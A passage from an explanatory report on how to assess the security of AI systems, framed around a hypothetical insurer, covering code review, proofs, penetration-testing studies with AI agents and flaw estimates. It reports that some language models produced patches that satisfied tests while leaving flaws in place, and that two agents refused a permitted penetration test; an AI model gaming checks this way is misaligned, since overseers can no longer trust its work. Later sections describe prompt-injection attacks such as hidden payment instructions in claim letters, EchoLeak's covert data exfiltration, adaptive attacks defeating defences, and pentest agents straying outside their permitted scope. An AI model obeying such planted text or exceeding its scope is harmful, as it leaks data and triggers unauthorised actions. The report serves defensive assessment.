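The two short-term remedies, safe loading and scanning, have also failed in some cases. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in the `weights_only` mode. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, which affected version 2.5.1 and earlier. Promptfoo filed seven security advisories against existing scanners for model files, including one for a universal bypass with the maximum severity score of 10. Promptfoo offers its own scanner, which it says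 raised no false alarms on thousands of real models, but this figure doesn't show how many malicious files the scanner would miss. "Loaded in safe mode" and "scanned, nothing found" are therefore weak evidence unless the report gives the versions of the loader and the scanner, and even then it is safer to refuse pickle files from outside.

### Published reviews

The YOLOv7 review illustrates how much a small team can find. It took two engineer-weeks for the threat model and two for the code, and covered one recorded version of the software. The reviewers found twelve security issues and rated five high, two medium, four low and one informational. All five high-rated issues could let an attacker run commands or code. The reviewers concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as self-driving cars.

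It is less clear how many of these issues the tools found. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) attributes one security issue to the company's own rules for Semgrep, a pattern-matching tool, and only code-quality issues to CodeQL, which runs queries over code. The full report says more generally that scanning tools uncovered several security issues. The tools took so little effort to run that the reviewers advised the developers to use them routinely.

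According to the report, the reviewers had no time to compare the models' code with the academic papers that specified it, so an approver would need another review to find out whether the detector computed what its designers intended. The reviewers also read only the most critical utility functions, and they excluded outside libraries except where those could affect YOLOv7's own code.

Hugging Face commissioned Trail of Bits to review Gradio, a tool for building web interfaces to models, before the release of version 5. *Application security assessment* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes how the team examined a large codebase in Python, JavaScript and Go within two weeks. The client said that many of the issues required a deep understanding of how Gradio worked. This is a satisfied client's opinion, published in the reviewer's promotional material, so an approver should ask for the full report.

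Korczynski and Korczynski's more recent review was broader but shallower. They spent four hours manually reviewing each of 25 projects, looking mainly for critical flaws, both traditional ones and those on OWASP's list for language-model applications. They found ten flaws specific to AI. Vulnerabilities had been published for thirteen of the projects in the previous two years, but only one of those vulnerabilities belonged to a class on the OWASP list. Finding ten more in about 100 hours suggests that few people had looked for them before. The review does not attribute its findings to individual projects, so it can't support the approval of any one of them, and four hours without a finding is weak evidence that a project is secure. In one project, the reviewers also used fuzzing, in which a program feeds large numbers of generated inputs to the code to make it fail. This found nearly 50 bugs,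 at least ten of them relevant to security.

Companies still commission such work. Trail of Bits lists audits of OpenAI OpenClaw and of part of Google's Private AI Compute from September 2026.

### What reading can establish

Code review can examine paths that penetration testers would struggle to reach. The insurer's training script may have a branch that runs only when it resumes after a crash, and that loads a half-finished model from a shared folder. A reviewer can simply read the branch, but testers would have to cause a crash at the right moment to reach it. However, a reviewer may report a path that no attacker could use in practice. A penetration tester can try the path when it matters whether an attacker could use it.

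Code review can also show that a check is missing. If testers try to replace a model file and fail, they have shown only that their attempts failed. A reviewer can establish that the program never verifies the file, but has to follow every route by which the file can reach the loader.

Reviewers can also trace a flaw to its root cause. In YOLOv7, an attacker could reach the same `eval` call through a configuration file or through a pretrained model that contained its own configuration. If a tester had found only the first route, the developers might have added checks for configuration files and left the second route open. Crighton and colleagues advised removing `eval`.

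A reviewer should read the repair itself and not rely only on a test that now passes. This matters more now that language models write many of the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed all known routes of attack and did not wrongly change the application's behaviour. Few repairs met this standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. However, some scenarios deliberately gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and newer models may do better.

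Some flaws cannot be traced to a particular line of code. Korczynski and Korczynski examined an application that answers questions about documents users upload. They planted text in one document that made the model give harmful health advice and leave out other documents. They found the flaw by considering who supplies the documents, and could not point to a line of code that caused it. The application worked as its programmers intended, but its design relied on the documents being harmless.

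The weights are harder to review because reviewers cannot tell by reading them which claims the fraud classifier will pass or whether it contains a backdoor. But reviewers can establish which file the system loads, where it came from, and whether it is the file the testers attacked. The review report should therefore include the checksum of the weights as well as the version of the code.

### More code than people can read

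Organisations may also tell an approver that colleagues review every code change. This everyday review is lighter than a commissioned security review, and AI has made it harder to sustain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

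Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half of all changes continued to receive human approval without comment.

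He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and developers do not reverse a change because of a security flaw they have not noticed. The study also covers only one company, with unusually generous access to AI tools.

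An approver who is told that "all code is reviewed" can no longer assume that a person has read it. The insurer could report what share of code changes people read, and require a human reviewer for the parts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the payment function, the model loader and the prompt templates.

### Proofs in place of reading

For some narrow properties, reading the code can be replaced by a machine-checked proof, a mathematical argument that a program behaves in a stated way, written so that another program can verify every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Anthropic and the company Theorem produced with the language model Claude for 123 open-source libraries. The companies started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which try many inputs, whereas a proof can cover every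 input up to a given size.

The proofs cover 239 test entry points, or about two per library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). An entry point is where a test program passes its input to the library. Each proof applies to one compiled, single-threaded test program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. It shows that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code).

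The proof is stronger than anything a person could establish about the same property by reading the code, but it does not cover functions that the test program never calls, or a version compiled for another type of processor. A library could also return a wrong answer, or reveal one customer's data to another, without crashing. In some cases, the proof applies to a corrected library because Claude first had to repair bugs that it found, so an owner who still runs the old version can't rely on it.

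Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof checker Rocq verifies them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives their total length as about 180 million lines. People do have to read the specification, the exact statement of what the proof establishes, and the model of the machine. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that these have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but their point holds regardless, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless to an approver.

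Proofs can also rule out more than crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the software that encrypts messages in Signal, including that an attacker who obtains today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, which is still a substantial amount to review.

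The insurer could ask for proof that the library that opens claimants' attachments cannot crash, since a malformed file could give an outsider control of the server. A proof that the language model never obeys a claimant's letter would first need an exact definition of obeying that distinguishes it from the influence the letter is supposed to have on the model's answer.

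## How many flaws human and AI testers find

A test report lists the flaws testers found, but the approver has to guess how many they missed. Researchers can measure this by planting flaws in a program, or by having several people or tools examine the same system and comparing the results.

### Reviewers with and without a prompt

In an experiment in Finifter's dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, 30 hired developers reviewed the code of a small content management system, which is software for running an editable website. The system had seven known flaws, and nobody found all of them. Results varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a willingness to report doubtful cases. The experiment covers only one application,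 but it suggests that a reviewer's years of experience are weak evidence of a thorough review.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers miss flaws because nobody asks them to look for any. They hid two flaws in a proposed code change and had 150 people, most of them software engineers, review it online. The code wrote users' sensitive data to a log along with an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can quickly break.

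Of the 33 reviewers who received no instructions about security, one noticed the leak into the log (3%) and seven noticed MD5 (21%). Of the 41 who were simply told to look for security flaws, 19 noticed the leak (46%) and 25 noticed MD5 (61%), so the share who noticed MD5 roughly tripled. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but their figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who did not.

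Two more groups received the same instruction and a security checklist. One of the checklists was tailored to the planted flaws, but neither group found significantly more flaws than the reviewers who had only the instruction.

Some reviewers said they had focused on the structure and readability of the code. Three did not consider security their job, and one of them assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". The same thing could easily happen at the insurer if its engineers rely on the penetration testers to find security flaws while the testers assume that the engineers have already reviewed the code. An approver should therefore ask what instructions the reviewers received. Routine approval by a colleague probably resembles the work of the group that received no instructions.

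Even with the instruction, about half of the reviewers missed the leak. If their misses were independent, two such reviewers would both miss it about 29% of the time, and three would all miss it about 16% of the time. But colleagues may well miss the same flaws. Many of the reviewers who missed MD5 did not know it was weak, and people who work and train together may share such gaps in knowledge.

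### Different methods find different flaws

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner compared manual code review with an automated attack tool on nine versions of a web application written to the same specification. Every version had at least one flaw. Finifter concluded that manual review was more effective, but that the two methods were complementary because they did better on different types of flaw. The comparison does not show that reviewers outperform human penetration testers, because a tool carried out the attacks.

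Austin and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, included human testers. They applied up to four methods to each of three systems for health records:

- exploratory penetration testing, in which people invent attacks as they go
- systematic penetration testing, in which people first write test cases and then carry them out
- automated attack tools, which send hostile inputs to the running system
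- static analysis.

No method found every type of flaw. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) gives some of the older study's figures. In one system, six exploratory testers found eight flaws in a combined 30 hours. In another, a single tester found nothing in 15 hours, which would have looked reassuring on its own, but the automated attack tool reported 22 flaws in the same system.

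Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. They found 1,033 different flaws and classed 329 of them as more severe.

| Method | Flaws found | More severe | Found by no other method | Flaws per hour (students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory penetration testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
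| Systematic penetration testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

All four methods found only one flaw in common, error pages that revealed details of the system. Static analysis produced by far the longest list, but more than 80% of its entries were less severe. The exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 serious injection flaws, so an approver who compared only the totals would choose the wrong method for finding them.

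Results also varied widely by tool. One of the two static analysis tools found no injection flaws, while the other found 58. About 5% of one attack tool's alerts were false alarms, compared with about 91% of the other's. A statement that static analysis was run therefore means little unless the report names the tool.

The hourly rates depend heavily on who did the work. They come from students, who were most productive with exploratory testing. When the researchers used static analysis, they found an estimated 18 to 32 flaws an hour. It also took 62 students to find the 185 flaws from exploratory testing, an average of about three each, and a normal commercial team is much smaller.

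Even the totals depend on how people count. The attack tools raised 787 correct alerts, but many of these pointed to the same underlying problem, and Elder and colleagues counted 23 flaws. They suspect that the older study counted alerts, which would help explain why its attack tool apparently found 710 flaws in one system. Testers who report "30 findings" should state whether they counted underlying problems or individual symptoms.

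All of these studies examined ordinary software. Their figures are a reasonable guide for the insurer's website or payment function, but none of the participants had to find a poisoned training record or get a language model to follow hidden instructions.

### AI agents on a live network

Language models were unreliable code reviewers at first. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), GPT-4o detected about 56% of security flaws, though newer models did better in a later retest. Reading code files is easier to set up than a penetration test, in which an agent has to decide where to look.

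*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares ten professionals with several AI agents on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one language model supervises others and a separate component checks each finding before submission.

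The ten professionals found 49 different flaws in total, and each found between 3 and 13. Eight of them reported no false findings. ARTEMIS ran in two configurations, which each reported 11 findings. The first combined models from several companies, and nine of its findings were valid. It came second overall under a scoring system that rewarded severe flaws and technically difficult attacks. The second used only GPT-5, and it came seventh, with only six valid findings.

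Some of the false alarms came from simple misunderstandings. For example, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned a success code, but the server had actually sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this immediately.

The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 applies to the GPT-5 configuration. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten hours of the comparison, the GPT-5 configuration cost about $182 and produced six valid findings, while the second-placed one cost about $590 and produced nine. Neither figure includes the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

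Other agents did worse than ARTEMIS. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped after less than 20 minutes, and four of its seven findings were valid. Two other systems refused the task, even though they used some of the same models as ARTEMIS. An approver therefore needs to know both the model and the software that ran it.

Lin and colleagues also found flaws that one side consistently missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS examined the same tool, reported lesser problems and moved on. It found the serious flaw only after the researchers gave it hints. All ten professionals missed a flaw in an old server because their browsers would not open its outdated encrypted page. Both ARTEMIS configurations reached the server without a browser and found the flaw. Six of the professionals had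 found the same flaw in a newer server, so they knew how to find it.

The conditions were somewhat artificial. The IT department knew about the test and let through actions it would normally have blocked. Most commercial tests also last one to two weeks. The sample was too small for reliable statistical comparisons. The models date from 2025, and later ones are considerably better at attacks.

### Stronger models in 2026

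In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes the ability to find a flaw from the ability to write an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw.

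The evidence for better exploits is strong. Across about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. In April, 21 organisations together recorded 142% more high and critical flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic's programme provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and organisations that search more find more flaws with any capable model. Epoch AI therefore can't attribute the increase to Mythos Preview alone.

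Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a harder test because people and AI tools had already searched its code extensively. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier tools had already found what this model could find. That is plausible, but curl may still have flaws that all the tools overlook.

The developers of curl remarked on how few false alarms there were. Four out of five is a high rate, but four is a small number for people who have to check every report. Better exploits also reduce the work of checking, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real.

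Checking and repairing flaws has become a bottleneck. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for only 629, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had found more, but people have to check findings independently before Anthropic discloses them, which limits how many it can disclose. An owner who buys an AI-run test should therefore budget for checking and repairs. The approver should ask how many findings someone has confirmed and how many the owner has fixed, because the number of reported findings is a poor measure of the system's current security.

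### Scope, logs and evidence in AI-run tests

An AI agent running a penetration test can try thousands of actions in a night without anyone reading them. Dos Santos (2026) writes in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* that the controls on such a test belong in the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. A limit that appears only in the model's instructions may fail if the model follows a link to another company's server.

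Under this framework, the client issues a signed permission that lists the targets, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The harness compares every action with the permission and blocks anything outside it. Nothing the model reads or decides during the test can widen the scope.

Dos Santos tested NeuroSploit, an open-source harness he developed. It rejected altered permissions and wrong signing keys, detected expired permissions, and removed an unauthorised machine from its list of targets. But when the main target was outside the permission, NeuroSploit scanned it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. Even his own six-case test found a serious gap. Before an AI-run test, the owner should ask for a similar trial using forbidden targets that the owner controls.

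Suppose the insurer tells an agent that it is working in a simulation, but a configuration error has left the agent's machine connected to the internet. The agent might then attack another company's server as if it were part of the exercise. An instruction to stay inside the simulation might not prevent this, because the insurer has told the agent that everything it can reach is simulated.

The rules of engagement should therefore require technical barriers. The insurer could allow the agent's machine to connect only to listed addresses and, before the test begins, have someone check from inside that machine that other connections fail. The agent should have correct information about which systems are real. The rules should also state that it must stop if it finds an unexpected system, although the owner shouldn't rely on it to stop. Lin and colleagues could end a session in three separate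 ways: stopping the agent's program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The insurer needs a named person who can use at least one of these at any time during the test, and a contact list for outside organisations that the agent might affect.

Complete logs let the owner reconstruct what happened. In the framework, each entry records an action, its target, the decision to allow or block it, and the result. Each entry also includes a checksum calculated partly from the previous entry's checksum, so later deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain of checksums. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every checksum, so the harness must regularly save the latest one where that person cannot change it. NeuroSploit did not yet have this safeguard.

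Findings need evidence that someone can check without trusting the model. For SQL injection, NeuroSploit requires that the server repeatedly respond differently to an attack than to a normal request. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another user's browser, it requires a browser to run a harmless marker. Fixed programs check this evidence before any language model evaluates the finding.

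Strict evidence requirements reduce false alarms but can hide real flaws. On a practice website known to be vulnerable to SQL injection, NeuroSploit reported no confirmed findings because its agents stopped before producing the required evidence. The test report should therefore list unconfirmed suspicions separately instead of deleting them. It should also distinguish the damage testers demonstrated from the damage an attacker could cause. Otherwise, it might understate the risk when testers properly stop before a false payment leaves the queue.

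A finding can be replayed only if the report records the conditions that produced it. In another run against a practice website, NeuroSploit produced 27 findings in about three and a half hours. It saved evidence for each one, but not the version or settings of the language model that ran the test. An engineer can retry each attack but can't repeat the search exactly. If the target is a model, the record must also include the target's weights, prompt and settings, and the number of successful and failed attempts.

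### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many flaws a system has. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of those fish carry a mark. When the method is used for flaws, two testers take the place of the two catches.

Suppose two testers separately examine the insurer's claims website. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 distinct flaws.

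The second tester found 6 of the first tester's 12 flaws, or half. If the second tester is equally good at finding the other flaws, then the 10 flaws on their list are about half of all the flaws on the website. The estimated total is therefore 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Since 16 are known, about four remain to be found. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With 5 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17. A disagreement over whether two entries describe the same flaw can therefore change the result considerably.

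The calculation assumes that the second tester is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first tester found it. This assumption fails when the testers share blind spots. Suppose the website has 40 flaws, and neither tester has the means to find 20 of them. The testers could still find 12 and 10 of the other flaws, with 6 in common. The formula would again give an estimate of 20, which leaves four flaws to find, when 24 actually remain. In the university network, all ten professionals missed the old server's flaw for the same reason, so comparing their lists could not have accounted for it.

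The estimate can be too low even if the testers have some chance of finding each flaw. Suppose 10 of the 40 flaws are easy and 30 are hard, and each tester has an 80% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each tester will find 8 easy flaws and 3 hard ones, or 11 in total. Both will find the same 6.4 easy flaws and 0.3 hard ones, or 6.7 in total. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 6.7, or about 18, which is less than half the true number. The easy flaws create most of the overlap and make the search look more complete than it was. Similarly, on the university network, most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

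The formula can also greatly overestimate the number of flaws. If one tester concentrates on the login page and the other on file uploads, they will have few findings in common even if they have found nearly everything. In the OpenMRS results, an extreme case, exploratory testing found 185 flaws and static analysis found 823, with only one in common, so the formula gives 185 × 823 / 1 = 152,255. The two methods targeted largely different kinds of flaw, so their small overlap is almost no help in estimating how many remain.

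To get a usable estimate, the insurer should give both testers the same scope, collect their lists before they talk to each other, and apply one rule for what counts as a separate flaw. The approver can then treat the result as a rough minimum for the number of flaws. The estimate covers the whole system, unlike a bound on how often a particular attack succeeds, but it cannot rule out any type of flaw, which a machine-checked proof can sometimes do.

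Two runs of the same AI model are a poor choice for this purpose because they probably share blind spots. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, warns that one model tends to look at code the same way each time, and recommends using different models to find flaws and to check them. How the agents work together may also matter. PentesterLab (2026), in a weekly review of AI security news, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Coordinated agents found many flaws that independently assigned agents missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little.

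The insurer therefore has to choose between testers with different methods, who will probably find more flaws, and testers with similar methods, who make the estimate easier to interpret but are more likely to share blind spots. If neither tester finds any flaws, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and gives no estimate. This could easily happen with a backdoor in the fraud classifier, because neither tester is likely to guess the trigger.

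## Attacks that use only permitted inputs

An insurance claimant can attack a language model that handles claims without exceeding any permission. The claimant sends a letter, as the system allows, but hides instructions in it that cause the model to trigger a payment. The model is also permitted to call the payment function. Penetration testers who look for ways past access controls may therefore report nothing, and code reviewers may find that every line does what its programmer intended.

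Such attacks still cause familiar kinds of damage. Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite Rosenberg and colleagues, who matched attacks on models with the traditional aims of computer security: extraction and inference attacks threaten confidentiality, evasion threatens integrity, and resource exhaustion threatens availability.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Security staff often take prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection when they first encounter it. The centre published David C's article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

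Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries, which send commands and a visitor's text to the database separately so that the text can never run as a command. A code reviewer can then confirm that the flaw is gone by checking every query in the program.

This fix is not available for a language model, because the model receives its instructions and the letter together. Developers can mark the letter as data or train the model to prioritize their own instructions, but these measures only make it less likely to follow instructions in the letter. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. A reviewer can confirm that the insurer's program follows good practice by marking letters correctly, but still not know how often the attack works.

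David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable. No product removes the residual risk, and a language model may be the wrong tool for owners who cannot tolerate it.

The article recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. It also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the insurer's model could do no more while reading a claimant's letter than the claimant could, so it could not pay anyone, and the insurer would lose much of the system's benefit. The insurer could instead keep automatic payments and set a low limit in the payment function. This would cap the loss, but hidden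 instructions could still make the model pay a small claim that the insurer should have refused.

### Testing for indirect prompt injection

An attacker only needs to put text where the model will read it. An ordinary penetration test can show what would happen after a hostile output, and a code reviewer can list the places where outside text enters the prompt and the tools the model can call afterwards. Testers have to attack the model repeatedly to find out how often it follows instructions in such text.

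*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, describes the usual form of such a test. Testers pair a user task with an injection task and set a rule for judging whether the attacker succeeded. At the insurer, the user task might be to assess a claim for a damaged bicycle, and the injection task to trigger a payment that the policy excludes. A program would then check the payment queue for that payment. Checking the queue is more reliable than reading the model's answer, because a model may carry out the hidden instruction without mentioning it.

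Owners can hire an outside company to run the test. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, each from the point where hostile text could arrive. It placed attacks only where an arbitrary outsider could reasonably reach. An AI model wrote the attacks, and because it had trained against Claude models, the report advises caution when comparing results across models. An approver who sees a low attack success rate should ask which models the attacker had practised on.

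Testers can also look for attacks that aren't already known. Trail of Bits audited the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, starting from a threat model centred on machine learning, and found four injection techniques that could extract private data from a user's Gmail account.

### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. In each, the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. With few exceptions, an attack succeeded only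 if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is out of date.

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, or 12.8% of the roughly 67,600 submissions. If a test report gives only a percentage, the approver cannot tell which rate it is.

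Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real claimant would have neither advantage. But participants could not follow up over several turns. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

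*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026 on longer jobs, such as repairing or deploying software through a command line. The researchers hid instructions in places an agent would come across while working, including file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. The benchmark combines 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios, from stealing keys to creating administrator accounts, and the researchers collected 26,220 attacked runs without any defence. When a language model judged the runs, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Fixed checks of the machine's final state put the average at 15.4%, which shows how much a result can depend on the scoring method.

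The average is of little use to the insurer, because the 19 models include small and old ones. But no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so the insurer can't count on refusals to alert it to an attack. Attacks also succeeded only slightly less often against models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (the correlation was −0.28), so buying a more capable model is not a dependable defence.

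### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, shows how an injection combines with ordinary software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from the account of Aim Security, the company that discovered it in January 2025.

An attacker sent an employee what looked like a normal business email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and the instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email.

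Microsoft had installed defences against each part of this attack. A classifier screened for injections, but the email's wording got past it. A filter removed outside links from answers, but failed to catch one way of writing them. A browser policy blocked images from unknown sites, but the image request went through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published it in June. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it.

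EchoLeak is only partly an example of an attack that needs no faulty code. Reddy and Gujral match its steps with familiar categories of web flaw, such as broken access control and server-side request forgery. A code reviewer could have noticed the gap in the link filter, and a penetration tester could have found the permitted service by assuming that Copilot might output anything. Either discovery could have led to a fix that blocked this route for the data. But Copilot would still have followed the email's instructions, and another attacker could have looked for a different route.

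### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Vendors and researchers have published many defences against prompt injection, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The tests used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

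In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. The researchers used three kinds of program: one calculated changes to the attack from the model's internals, one trained a language model to write better attacks, and one produced new attacks from the most successful earlier ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best.

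| Technique | What the defence does | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds or repeats instructions, or marks which text to trust | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign: 96%; Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to flag hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
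| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test to see whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

A fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had similarly good results against fixed attacks and also did worse against the adaptive one. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, but the adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time even without that knowledge.

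On a selection of cases, the human participants together broke every defence, while the program that evolved attacks succeeded in 69% of the cases. This result compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that the two testers an insurer can afford would do better than software.

The researchers tested different defences on different tasks, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences. The attackers in these tests also had plenty of computing power, could try again and again and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. A claimant who sends one letter and waits for a reply is in a much weaker position, unless they have their own copy of the filter, and some of these filters are freely available.

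Wording alone can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, resisted all ten types of attack in a basic set, which included plainly worded, hidden and encoded instructions. Another wording that asked for the same leak succeeded every time. The researchers then changed only the name of the field where the model was to put the secret and the brief justification for that field. The model leaked the secret in all 10 runs when the field was presented as a signature and in none of 20 when it was presented as a credential.

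Changing one element at a time in this way shows the owner what a defence responds to. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) combines isolated variables with adaptive attacks in a study of 14 models. According to eSecurity Planet's *J.D. Salbego* (2026), Salbego runs ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents. An approver should therefore give more weight to the study's method than to any conclusion about what to buy.

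Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a set of cases in which attacks had often worked. Filters reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Stricter instructions in the prompt reduced it to 14.3%, though some models became worse at their ordinary work. These attacks came from prepared templates. Adaptive attacks defeated similar prompting defences more than 95% of the time, so the insurer shouldn't treat 14.3% as the success rate for an attacker who studied its prompt. Stricter instructions are still worth having because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

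### Evasion

The filters in the table are themselves trained classifiers, so attacks on them are also evasion attacks. Each successful attack had to get past the filter as harmless and still make the main model act. Similarly, a fraudster has to request money from the insurer with a false claim that the fraud classifier accepts as honest. Nasr and colleagues recall a similar pattern in a decade of research on altered images, where defences published at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks.

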